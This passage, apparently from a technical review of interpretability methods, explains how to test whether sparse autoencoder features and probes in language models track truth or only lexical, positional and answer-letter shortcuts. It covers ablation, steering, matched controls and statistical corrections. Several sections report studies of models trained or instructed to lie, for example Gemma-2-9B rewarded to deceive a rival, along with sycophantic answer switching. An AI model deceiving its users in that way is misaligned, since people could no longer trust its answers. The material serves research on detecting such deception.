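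$$r = \frac{\bar a_{\text{word only}} - \bar a_{\text{neither}}}{\bar a_{\text{meaning only}} - \bar a_{\text{neither}}} = \frac{1.0-0.5}{8.0-0.5} \approx 0.07.$$

A similar ratio is informative for the Gemma-3-12B features in layer 22, although the reasoning texts there still contain their usual words. The features' average activation was 417 on web text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. Injection closed 94% of the gap, which the paper describes as parity with reasoning text. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection closed 36% of the gap. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the averages, and the inserted tokens seem to activate a typical feature much less than real reasoning text does.

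The threshold for firing can cause the same mistake. If a feature's activation is always 0.4 on "myth", 8 on corrections and 0 elsewhere, counting any activation above zero as firing gives a word effect of 0.5 and a meaning effect of 0.5. With a threshold of 4, the word effect is 0 and the meaning effect is 1. Reporting the firing rates at several thresholds shows this difference. Weak activations can still matter if the word is very common, since 0.4 on each of 20 tokens adds up to the same total as 8 on one token.

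### Revising a feature's label

The same kind of testing can improve automatic labels. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose four explanations of a feature from the ten excerpts that activated it most strongly, then write new texts to test each one. After seeing the activations on those texts, GPT-5 accepted, rejected or revised the explanation, or tried another text.

In three of the paper's four examples, the label became more lexical. One feature was labeled as negative contractions ending in "n't", but it fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". Another, labeled as land-based habitats, animals and planets, detected the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. A third responded more to the string "IllegalArgument" than to Java exceptions in general.

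The remaining example tests one word in two senses. A Gemma-2-2B feature fired on "lock" in program code that coordinates parallel tasks, but not in a sentence about locking a door. This rules out a simple detector for "lock", but it doesn't separate the meaning from the format, because the feature might respond to "lock" in any code. Testing the feature on a plain English explanation of programming locks, and on code for an electronic door lock, would help settle this.

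Han and colleagues compared these labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. They measured how often new text written using the label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activations on unseen text. Averaged over the models and layers, the first score rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with these, and the second from 0.64 to 0.71.

Writing text that activates a feature is easiest when the label names one exact word, so the larger gain may partly reflect how specific the labels are. A label can also score well on this measure while missing other things that activate the feature. The test texts are mainly ones that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. If GPT-5 tested "debunking" with sentences that all contained "myth", a feature that only detects the word "myth" would pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)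 found that random baselines were competitive with fully trained SAEs on four evaluation metrics, so high scores for explanations can also be misleading.

Choosing better negative examples, meaning texts that don't activate the feature, can make the tests harder. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for negative sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the feature. For the "myth" detector, a debunking that avoids the word "myth" is a much better negative example than a cake recipe. The labels "debunking" and "the word 'myth'" both correctly predict that the recipe won't activate the feature, but only the lexical label predicts this for the debunking. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that close negatives exposed biases in existing explanation methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. They also split each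 explanation into components and refine it step by step, which helps when a feature responds to several unrelated things.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids example texts. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. This may produce explanations that the excerpts with the strongest activations would not suggest. However, the decoder direction does not determine where a feature fires, so such an explanation should still be tested on the four kinds of text before anyone uses it to describe when the feature is active.

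## Testing a feature by changing its activation

Running the model on varied texts shows when a feature fires. To test whether the model uses the feature, the experimenter has to ablate it or steer with it and record the truthfulness margin on every question. Nearly any large edit moves the margin somewhat, so the experimenter also has to compare the result with edits to similar features, and with edits to the same feature at other strengths, at other tokens and on other kinds of question.

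### Control features

Applying the same edit to a control feature shows how much of the effect would have occurred without editing the candidate feature. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, to make it resist harmful requests. The model's scores on several standard benchmarks fell. Amplifying a philosophy feature lowered them similarly, so the drop had little to do with refusal. Amplifying the philosophy feature also led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A truthfulness test would count that answer as false, even though the amplified feature was for philosophy and not truth.

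Features drawn at random from the whole SAE make poor controls for ablation. Most of them are inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The controls should fire about as often as the candidate, and the edits should be about the same size. If an edit moves feature $i$ from $a_{t,i}$ to $\tau_t$ at each token $t$, its size is

$$s_i = \|d_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\tau_t - a_{t,i})^2}.$$

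Suppose two features have decoder directions of length 1. The first has an activation of 8 on one token, and the second has an activation of 2 on each of four tokens. Both sets of activations total 8, but ablating the first feature is an edit of size 8, while ablating the second is an edit of size 4.

1. List the features that fire on a similar share of the questions, within a factor of two, and at the same kind of token.

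2. From these, keep about 99 whose edits are closest in size to the candidate's.

3. Add a few lexical controls, which are detectors for other words that occur about as often as the candidate's trigger word.

4. Apply the same edit to all of them. If $b$ of $K$ controls have an effect at least as large as the candidate's, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+K)$. With 99 controls it can't go below 0.01.

Matched controls can rule out general damage to the model as the cause of a change in score, but ablating a shortcut feature can easily have a larger effect than ablating the controls. This was true of most of the single-word features that Cho and colleagues ablated. The lexical controls help more here because they show how changing the activation of an ordinary word detector affects the score.

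### Strength, site and baseline

Steering a feature at only one strength gives little evidence about its effect. The experimenter should try several strengths, both raising and lowering the activation, and stay mostly within the range that the feature reaches in ordinary text. If adding 4 units raises the margin by 0.4 and subtracting 4 units lowers it by 0.4, the feature's direction probably affects the margin. If both changes lower the margin by 0.4, the edit is probably just damaging the model.

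It also matters where the feature is edited. A feature may be active in the question, in the answer options and at the last token of the prompt, so each of these places needs a separate run, as does position zero. It also helps to ablate the feature only at its trigger words, then only at the other tokens. If removing it at the trigger word "myth" has the same effect as removing it everywhere, its activity on other tokens contributed nothing to the answer.

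If the edit replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the baseline should be the full reconstruction, so that the reconstruction error doesn't count towards the feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses this baseline.

The same paper removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features produced the same pattern of changes each time. Features associated with a city's country had more regular effects than features associated with copying or following a rule given in the prompt, but even the country features' effects usually varied along several directions.

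A feature that supports true answers should help "No" on one question and "Yes" on another, so variation in its effect on a single word isn't a reason to reject it. Its effect on the true answer's margin over the false one should keep the same sign across questions. A feature that promotes "No" affects that word consistently, but its effect on the margin changes sign depending on whether "No" is the true answer. Experimenters should therefore record the effects on both the individual words and the margin.

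### Locating the effect

Suppose ablating a feature lowers accuracy by 3 points on 800 questions, a loss of 24 correct answers, and 120 of the questions contain the feature's trigger word. If all 24 losses are among those 120 questions, accuracy falls by 20 points on them and does not change on the other 680. We would expect this pattern if the feature were a lexical shortcut. If the losses were spread evenly across all 800 questions, only 3 or 4 would be on questions containing the word.

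Zero ablation can't affect a question on which the feature never fires, so ablating a word detector can't affect questions that lack its word. But ablating a semantic feature also tends to have more effect on the 120 questions that contain the word, because the word often accompanies the meaning. The experimenter should therefore divide the questions by meaning too. In this invented example, ablating either feature makes the model answer 24 fewer questions correctly.

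| Questions | Number | Lost with word detector | Lost with semantic feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word and false belief | 90 | 18 | 7 |
| Word only | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| False belief only | 210 | 0 | 17 |
| Neither | 470 | 0 | 0 |

For the semantic feature, accuracy falls by 5.8 points on questions with the word (7 of 120) and by 2.5 points on the rest (17 of 680). The middle rows rule out a shortcut, which those two figures alone might suggest. The semantic feature affects questions about false beliefs that never use the word, while the word detector affects questions that contain the word without the false belief.

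The 24 questions are also a net figure. The ablation may have made 24 right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 44 wrong and corrected 20. Both give a fall of 3 points, but the second suggests that the ablation pushes the model towards a particular word or letter. Counting the changes in each direction takes no extra runs. The saved strata can include the trigger word alongside negation and length.

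### Correcting for many tests

If an experimenter tests 16,384 features and none has a real effect, about 164 will still have a p-value below 0.01. If 250 features pass that threshold, about two thirds of them could be false positives. The list would look impressive anyway, because some of the features would have labels that sound relevant to truth.

The number of tests includes every combination of settings the experimenter tried. Three layers, five strengths and three sites make 45 tests per feature, which gives about 7,400 expected false positives across all features at the same threshold. For zero ablation, features that never fire on the test questions are not counted.

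The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5% across 16,384 features, each needs a p-value below about 0.000003. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

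$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{M},$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. The 20th smallest p-value out of 16,384 would have to be at most 0.00006. An experimenter who gets p-values from 10,000 random reshufflings can't obtain one below 0.0001, so 20 features could never pass, however strong their effects.

Testing fewer features is usually better. The experimenter can choose 50 candidates on half of the questions and run the interventions on the other half, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001 per feature. The experimenter must not use the second half to choose the features, the layer or the intervention strength.

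### The audit of Gemma 3

In a 2026 audit, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used many of these controls to test whether features that predict wrong answers also cause them. They studied the 1B and 4B instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features at two layers of each model. The questions came from eight datasets covering misconceptions, common sense, science, medicine and fact-checking: TruthfulQA, CommonSenseQA, HaluEval QA, Wiki-FACTOR, Med-HALT, MMLU, SciQ and FEVER.

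Each question appeared in three prompt templates and four answer orders. The model either gave a letter immediately, reasoned before giving one, or gave a letter and then explained it. These combinations produced about 1.47 million prompts. The researchers split the original questions into sets for finding features, checking them and testing the interventions.

Predicting errors worked moderately well. From SAE activations at the last token of the prompt, classifiers separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then gave each feature four artefact scores. Three of them use the share of a feature's variation that a grouping $g$ explains:

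$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\bar A_c - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the feature's maximum activation in the chosen part of prompt $i$, and $n_c$ and $\bar A_c$ are the number of prompts and the average activation in group $c$.

- **Option letter:** how much the activation depends on the letter of the correct answer, after removing differences between questions and templates.
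- **Prompt template:** how much it depends on the template, with the question and the answer order held fixed.
- **Answer order:** how much it varies when only the order of the answers changes.
- **Text:** its strongest association with the question's category, text lengths, similarity between answers, or vocabulary.

Suppose a feature's activation is 6 whenever the correct answer is A and 2 whenever it is B, C or D. After we subtract each question's average, the correct letter explains all the remaining variation, so the letter score is 1. Another feature might be more active for A and B on one question and for C and D on the next. Its letter score could be zero, but the answer-order score would still detect this pattern.

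The researchers turned each score into a percentile among the features tested in the same setting and took the highest of the four as the feature's artefact risk. Features with a risk above 0.80 failed. Because these are percentiles, one feature in five exceeds 0.80 on each score, regardless of how strong the associations are. If the four scores were independent, 59% of features would fail in a given setting.

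The answer-order score may also reject features worth keeping. Models often change their answer when the options are reordered, so the activation of a feature that tracked upcoming errors would change too.

Of 81,304 candidates found without using the correct answer's location, 2,205 passed the screen and several other requirements. The researchers kept the top 300 and narrowed these to 55, mostly by how consistently each feature's decoder direction pointed towards the right or the wrong letter. They edited each feature on up to ten test prompts per setting, choosing the prompts where it was most active. They tried setting its activation to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two and four standard deviations. The controls were randomly chosen features that were active on the test questions.

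| Edited tokens | Features | Edits | Mean absolute margin change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

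When the edits covered both the question and the options, selected features moved the margin more than the controls did (0.187 against 0.146, with a 95% interval of 0.014 to 0.067 for the difference). They also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, 0.189% against 0.058%. But across 41,280 edits they corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong, and the 35 corrections came from 14 feature-prompt pairs. The average signed change in the margin was close to zero. When the edits were made at the last token, the random features had the larger effect.

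Adjusting for the size of the edit and the context removed part of the advantage. The difference in margin change remained for edits to the options (0.049, interval 0.014 to 0.084), but the interval included zero for edits to the question alone and for the question and options combined.

The average effect of steering rose from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, but the effect grew at each step in only 51.8% of the feature–prompt pairs, compared with 46.6% for the controls. When the same question appeared in another template or with its answers in another order, the selected features were not detectably more consistent than random ones in whether they helped or hurt the right answer. This counts heavily against calling them truth features, because reordering the answers does not change which one is true.

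Repair is a hard test for these models. The 1B model got only 20.9% of the TruthfulQA prompts right, and on 73.5% of the prompts it gave a single wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70. A single edit also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. The controls were not individually matched for how often they fired or for the size of the edit, so the adjusted figures matter.

### HalluSAE under the same screen

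The audit's other comparison was with HalluSAE. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, developed it on Gemma-2-9B. They ranked features by how directly each one favours the wrong token over the right one:

$$C_i = a_i\,d_i\cdot(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $u_v$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to token $v$. A classifier on the top 100 features reached an AUC of 0.93 on HaluEval and 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With 100 random features from the same layers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.68.

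Chen and colleagues describe their features as causing the errors, but they tested only whether the features could detect errors and left interventions for later work. In one of their clearest examples, the errors associated with a feature all substitute the year "1993". That feature could be useful for detecting errors even if it only makes the model more likely to output that number.

When the formula is adapted to multiple-choice questions, the right and wrong tokens are option letters, so it favours features that point from one letter to another. This may help explain why 95.5% of HalluSAE's 711 features failed the screen in every setting where the classifier used them, far above the 59% expected from four independent scores. Only nine features passed in every setting.

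The high failure rate may be partly due to how often the features fire. HalluSAE's features had a median activation frequency of 58%, compared with about 0.13% for the audit's selected and random features. A feature that is zero on nearly every prompt can't correlate strongly with text length, so rare features probably pass the screen more easily.

The classifier's predictions weren't much better than the controls' either. Its AUROC was 0.775, and classifiers given 100 random active features reached 0.761.

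Edits to HalluSAE's features moved the margin up or down by an average of 1.76, but they changed the probability of the correct letter by only about half a percentage point. This can happen when the model is very confident. For example, if the correct letter trails by 8, a gain of 1.76 raises its probability from 0.03% to 0.2% of the leading letter's. The edits corrected 0.33% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.35% for edits to random features.

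### Reading the changed answers

The deception experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* shows why the direction of each change matters. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to answer incorrectly. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly by both the truth probe and the gradient changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True".

The ablation lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%, or from about 322 correct answers to 264. If it had restored honesty, accuracy would have risen, because the model would have changed "True" to "False" on false statements and "False" to "True" on true ones. Since 90 answers changed in all, the drop means that 74 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have been on true statements.

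A general shift towards "False" would produce this pattern even if the feature had nothing to do with honesty. Before the ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Suppose the ablation lowers the margin of "True" over "False" by 1.0 on every statement. Every "True" answer with a margin below 1.0 then becomes "False", and no "False" answer becomes "True". If the model is trying to answer incorrectly, its "True" answers should have the smallest margins when the statement is true, so the answers to true statements would change first.

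The paper interprets the features as carrying evidence that a statement is true, so removing them makes "False" more likely. But the features might just promote the word "True". To help separate these explanations, the experimenter could ask "Is this statement false?" and have the model answer "Yes" or "No". Removing the features should then make "Yes" more likely if they carry evidence of truth, but have little direct effect if they only promote the word "True". Running the same ablation while instructing the model to answer truthfully would also show whether the features have anything specific to do with deception.

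The researchers checked that every response was still a valid "True" or "False". This would catch broken output, but a model that answered "False" to everything would pass it.

Comparison with random features doesn't reveal such problems either. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, ablating 200 features of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of random sets of 200. The ablation made the model invent more answers, although it had at first looked like a way to control whether the model refuses questions it can't answer. When a language model graded the answers to questions about things Qwen was supposed to know, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

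### Selectivity and causal effect

A feature that fires very selectively may have little effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examined this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". A small SAE trained on such sentences had features that fired when a particular name was the right completion.

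For ten of these features, the study divided the feature's average activation when its name was the right completion by its average when that name was the other person's. These ratios ranged from about 5 to 322. The study then ablated each feature and measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. Ablating features with higher ratios tended to reduce the lead less (correlation −0.56). Ablating the "Sid" feature, which had the highest ratio, reduced the lead by 0.34, while ablating the "Jane" feature, with a ratio of 19, reduced it by 1.16.

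Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.88 to 0.11, and the two most selective features strongly influence the result. Still, the data give a reason not to rank candidates by selectivity alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found something similar with Gemma 2. Features whose activations matched the words they seemed to represent were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant, while features whose words matched their effect on the model's output steered much better.

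The name features also lost much of their effect when Munigety reworded the sentences. All ten still fired strongly, but ablating them reduced the lead by an average of only 0.42, compared with 0.89 on the original sentences. For "Sid", the reduction dropped from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore still fire on a paraphrase but lose much of its effect, so truthfulness experiments should repeat the ablation on the reworded questions.

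### Selected features with specific effects

Some selected features have effects that matched controls lack. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* had five models answer four sets of reasoning and science questions, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. The researchers took the features that were active at the answer in both runs and ablated them in the direct run, which substantially lowered the probability of the model's answer.

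Ablating an equal number of features active only in the direct run changed the probability very little, as did a control that matched the length of the removed vector. Adding more features from the direct run to the original ablation had a negligible further effect. These results are hard to explain as general damage to the model.

However, ablating the same number of the most active features had a slightly larger effect. Much of the shared features' importance may therefore come from how strongly they activate. The study also measured support for whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so its results are not specific to truth.

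The deception study had a similar result. Its 16 features accounted for 5.7% of the residual vector's length, and editing them changed 12.1% of the answers on average. The 16 features most closely aligned with the truth probe accounted for 13.9% of the length, but editing them changed only 6.1% of the answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%. The gap was smaller on statements not used to choose the features, where editing features chosen by both rankings changed 12.2% of the answers and editing an equal number chosen only by the probe changed 8.5%.

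In GPT-2, ablating a name feature lowered that name's lead by an average of 0.67 and had essentially no effect on sentences about other names. The effect was specific but small. The model still completed 98% of the sentences correctly after Munigety ablated fifteen such features together.

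## What a feature that tracks truth has to show

Ruling out shortcuts is only worthwhile if models also represent something that tracks truth. There is good evidence that they do, at least for simple facts, though most of it comes from probes rather than SAE features.

### Truth directions

A truth direction is a line in activation space that separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. To fit one, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements and records the activation $h$ at one position, usually the last token. A simple choice for the direction $w$ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression instead finds the $w$ whose score $w\cdot(h-\mu)$ best predicts the labels, where $\mu$ is the average activation over all the training statements. Suppose there are equally many true and false statements,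 with average activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then $\mu$ is (2, 1), and the difference between the averages gives $w = (2, 0)$. A new statement with the activation (2.5, 4) scores $2\times0.5+0\times3=1$, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as true.

A probe picks up anything that differs between the labelled groups, including shortcuts. An SAE learns without labels, so it may split a truth direction over several features or miss it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fitted truth direction accounts for 17% of the variation in activations for simple statements about cities and about 1% or less for arithmetic. Learning a direction that accounts for so little of the variation would hardly reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, so an SAE might have no truth feature even where a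 probe works.

### Negation and difficulty

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, these probes separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked true statements below false ones. We would expect this if the probes detect whether the city and the country belong together and ignore "not". For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but it pairs a city with the wrong country. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements also worked on negated ones. High accuracy on statements without negation is therefore a poor reason to choose an early layer.

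The harder tasks involved counting cities and checking arithmetic. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

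Most of the drop on counting appeared when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting. The longer sentences are probably not the main cause, because going from three to five cities made little further difference. Poulis and colleagues did not check the model's own answers, so some of the weak results may mean that the model can't do the task and so has no correct verdict for a probe to find.

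### Swapping the last token

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions fitted on the two formats were almost perpendicular. The probe reads the last token, which is a full stop in the bare statements and a colon in the prompts, so the difference might have come from the punctuation.

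To test this, they replaced the colon with a full stop. The new direction stayed very close to the old one, especially in the later layers, and was just as far from the direction for bare statements. This is direct evidence against a lexical shortcut based on the last token, but it does not rule out shortcuts based on words inside the statement.

Dropping "Answer" while keeping the question moved the direction back close to the one for bare statements. The direction apparently depended on whether the probe was applied to the activation at an answer cue. A truth feature found at the end of a statement may therefore not be the one active when the model answers, so experimenters should test both places.

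Two directions can also look unrelated and still give nearly the same scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, but if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second, weighting each entry by its variance gives a cosine of +0.98. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this result less surprising. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that two probes use different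 information, and transfer tests are more informative.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

The spectrum study used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, where the model gives up its original answer for the one the user prefers. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a direction that works across domains exists, even though training on a single domain doesn't find it.

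Some of the transfer may come from wording. The researchers had a language model turn true claims into false ones, sometimes by inserting "not", so negation is a sign of falsehood in much of this data, though it is a sign of truth in TruthfulQA. They varied the rewriting method to weaken such cues, but a classifier that used only surface features would show how strong the cues still are.

One probe failed to transfer partly because of how the researchers defined a lie. They trained it on a dataset in which they prompted the model to play a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie because it went against the request. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. Reversing its scores gives about 0.72, so it had learned something about factual truth, but with the labels flipped.

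### Steering with general and specific directions

To find directions that varied in generality, the researchers fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. They then fitted probes on single domains using what was left. Most of these directions classified statements well in their own domain but performed near chance in others.

The steering experiment on Llama-8B described earlier used these directions. Its margin was the difference in log probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the margin by an average of 0.05, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplies those odds by about 0.93.

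The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore mostly strengthened or weakened knowledge the model was already using. The effective directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the right one almost unchanged. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the likelihood of the wrong one more. The paper does not report steering with random directions of the same length, which would be a useful comparison for effects this small.

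The paper offers two explanations for the general direction's failure. The direction may mix factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Or it may be a sum of specific directions, in which case a probe can read the sum but only the specific directions influence the output. If a general direction fitted without the sycophancy data improved factual answers, the first explanation would be more likely.

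In either case, the result is evidence against a single truth feature that an experimenter could amplify to make a model more truthful. It seems more likely that the model has several features, each of which tracks truth in some domain. A feature that separates true from false statements only in geography could still be genuine, as long as it is labeled as specific to geography.

### How a truth signal can arise without lexical cues

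If certain words always appeared in true statements, a model could learn only those words. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a toy world without such words. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When each subject has its own attribute, every attribute is equally common in true and random sequences, so no single token indicates whether a sequence is true or random.

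A model benefits from working this out, because a wrong first attribute means the second is probably wrong too. With very many attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the loss on the last token by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the main experiment, with $\rho=0.99$ and 512 subjects, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A truth direction appeared after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

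In a simplified version of the model, the subject adds a vector for its predicted attribute, and the attribute that actually follows subtracts its own vector. The two largely cancel if the attribute is correct, but both remain if it is wrong, which makes the total vector longer. The model then rescales the total to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction.

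For example, suppose there is also a constant component of length 1 at right angles to the rest. For a true statement, the other components cancel, so the constant component is still 1 after rescaling. For a false statement, suppose four other components of length 1 remain, all at right angles to one another. The total length is $\sqrt5$, so rescaling shrinks the constant component to $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$. A cut-off at 0.7 along the constant component then separates true statements from false ones.

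Ravfogel and colleagues also tested some predictions in Llama3-8B. After two false statements about which languages people speak, the model gave the next correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower than after true statements. Steering along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. These results fit the theory, but a model that simply imitates the pattern of errors in its prompt would also produce them.

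The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label marks events that, according to the article, did not happen, so the collapse in "The bridge did not collapse" would be labelled "certain-false" even if the sentence is true.

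In the toy world, the "true" attribute is the most frequent one. A signal learned this way could favour a misconception over the fact if the misconception is more common in the training text. TruthfulQA consists of questions where this might happen, so a direction fitted on uncontroversial facts needs a separate test on them.

### Probes that merely coincide with truth

Truth can coincide with the answer a task requires, as well as with a word or a position. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on these trials cannot distinguish them.

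With a rival they are always opposites, so the probe's two AUROCs must add up to one:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, which shows that the information about the truth was still there, although the near-zero score had made it look lost.

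The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the models in that version lied on only some of the rival trials.

Testing a probe on more ally trials does not show whether it will work on rival trials. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, fitted under different prompts, both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

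Recovering the truth also doesn't show that the model uses it. Steering the lying Gemma model with a direction fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

SAE features can have the same ambiguity. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements under honest, deceptive or neutral instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average SAE activations under honest and neutral instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95, while those under deceptive instructions diverged sharply around layers 10 to 16. A few features fired almost exclusively under one instruction.

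The instructions also used different words, such as "honest" and "correctly" or "dishonest" and "incorrectly", and attention can carry information about these words to the last token. A feature that fires on every statement after "You are a dishonest AI assistant" distinguishes between the instructions but does not separate true statements from false ones. Long and colleagues did not ablate the features. A useful follow-up would reword the instructions and check whether any of these features separate true statements from false ones under the same instruction.

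### Results that would justify the label

A signal about truth can also come from the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes to detect wrong answers from 12 models and then blocked attention from the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, but those that didn't also stayed mostly the same when the researchers removed the question completely. In these cases, the probe can't have been checking the answer against the question. It may have used signs of uncertainty in the answer, or just its style.

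A good control is to give the same answer to two questions, one where it is true and one where it is false. For example, "Columbia" is the correct capital for South Carolina but not for Ohio. The answer's length, negation and hedging are the same in both cases.

The table combines this control with the earlier tests. Features cannot have negative activations, so a model may have separate features for truth and falsehood. A falsehood feature should show the opposite firing pattern and ablation effects.

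| Required result | Shortcut it excludes |
|---|---|
| The feature separates true from false without the BOS token or shared opening, and after added neutral text | BOS features and other positional cues |
| It fires on the meaning in new words and stays silent when the usual words lack that meaning | Single-word detectors |
| It fires on paraphrases of a true stock phrase but not on false statements that end in a stock phrase | Phrase-completion features |
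| It fires on an answer when it is true and not when the same answer is false | Length, negation and hedging in the answer |
| It still separates true from false when the statements contain "not" | Words that usually go together, and denial |
| It fires on an unfamiliar fact and not on a more common misconception | Frequency in the training text |
| One fixed threshold works under both honest and deceptive instructions, in several wordings | The expected answer, and words in the instruction |
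| Ablation lowers the margin more than ablating matched controls does | General damage to the model |
| The effect on the margin keeps its sign when the option letters, answer order or "Yes" and "No" change places | A preference for a letter, a place or a word |
| Ablation still has an effect on reworded questions without the trigger words | An effect that depends on the trigger word |

The first seven rows test when a feature fires, using the crossed texts described earlier where they apply. Passing them could justify saying that the feature tracks truth within the tested domains. The last three rows are needed to claim that the model uses the feature to give true answers. The deception experiment on Gemma-2-9B shows why the sign of the effect matters, because ablation changed many answers but mostly from "True" to "False".

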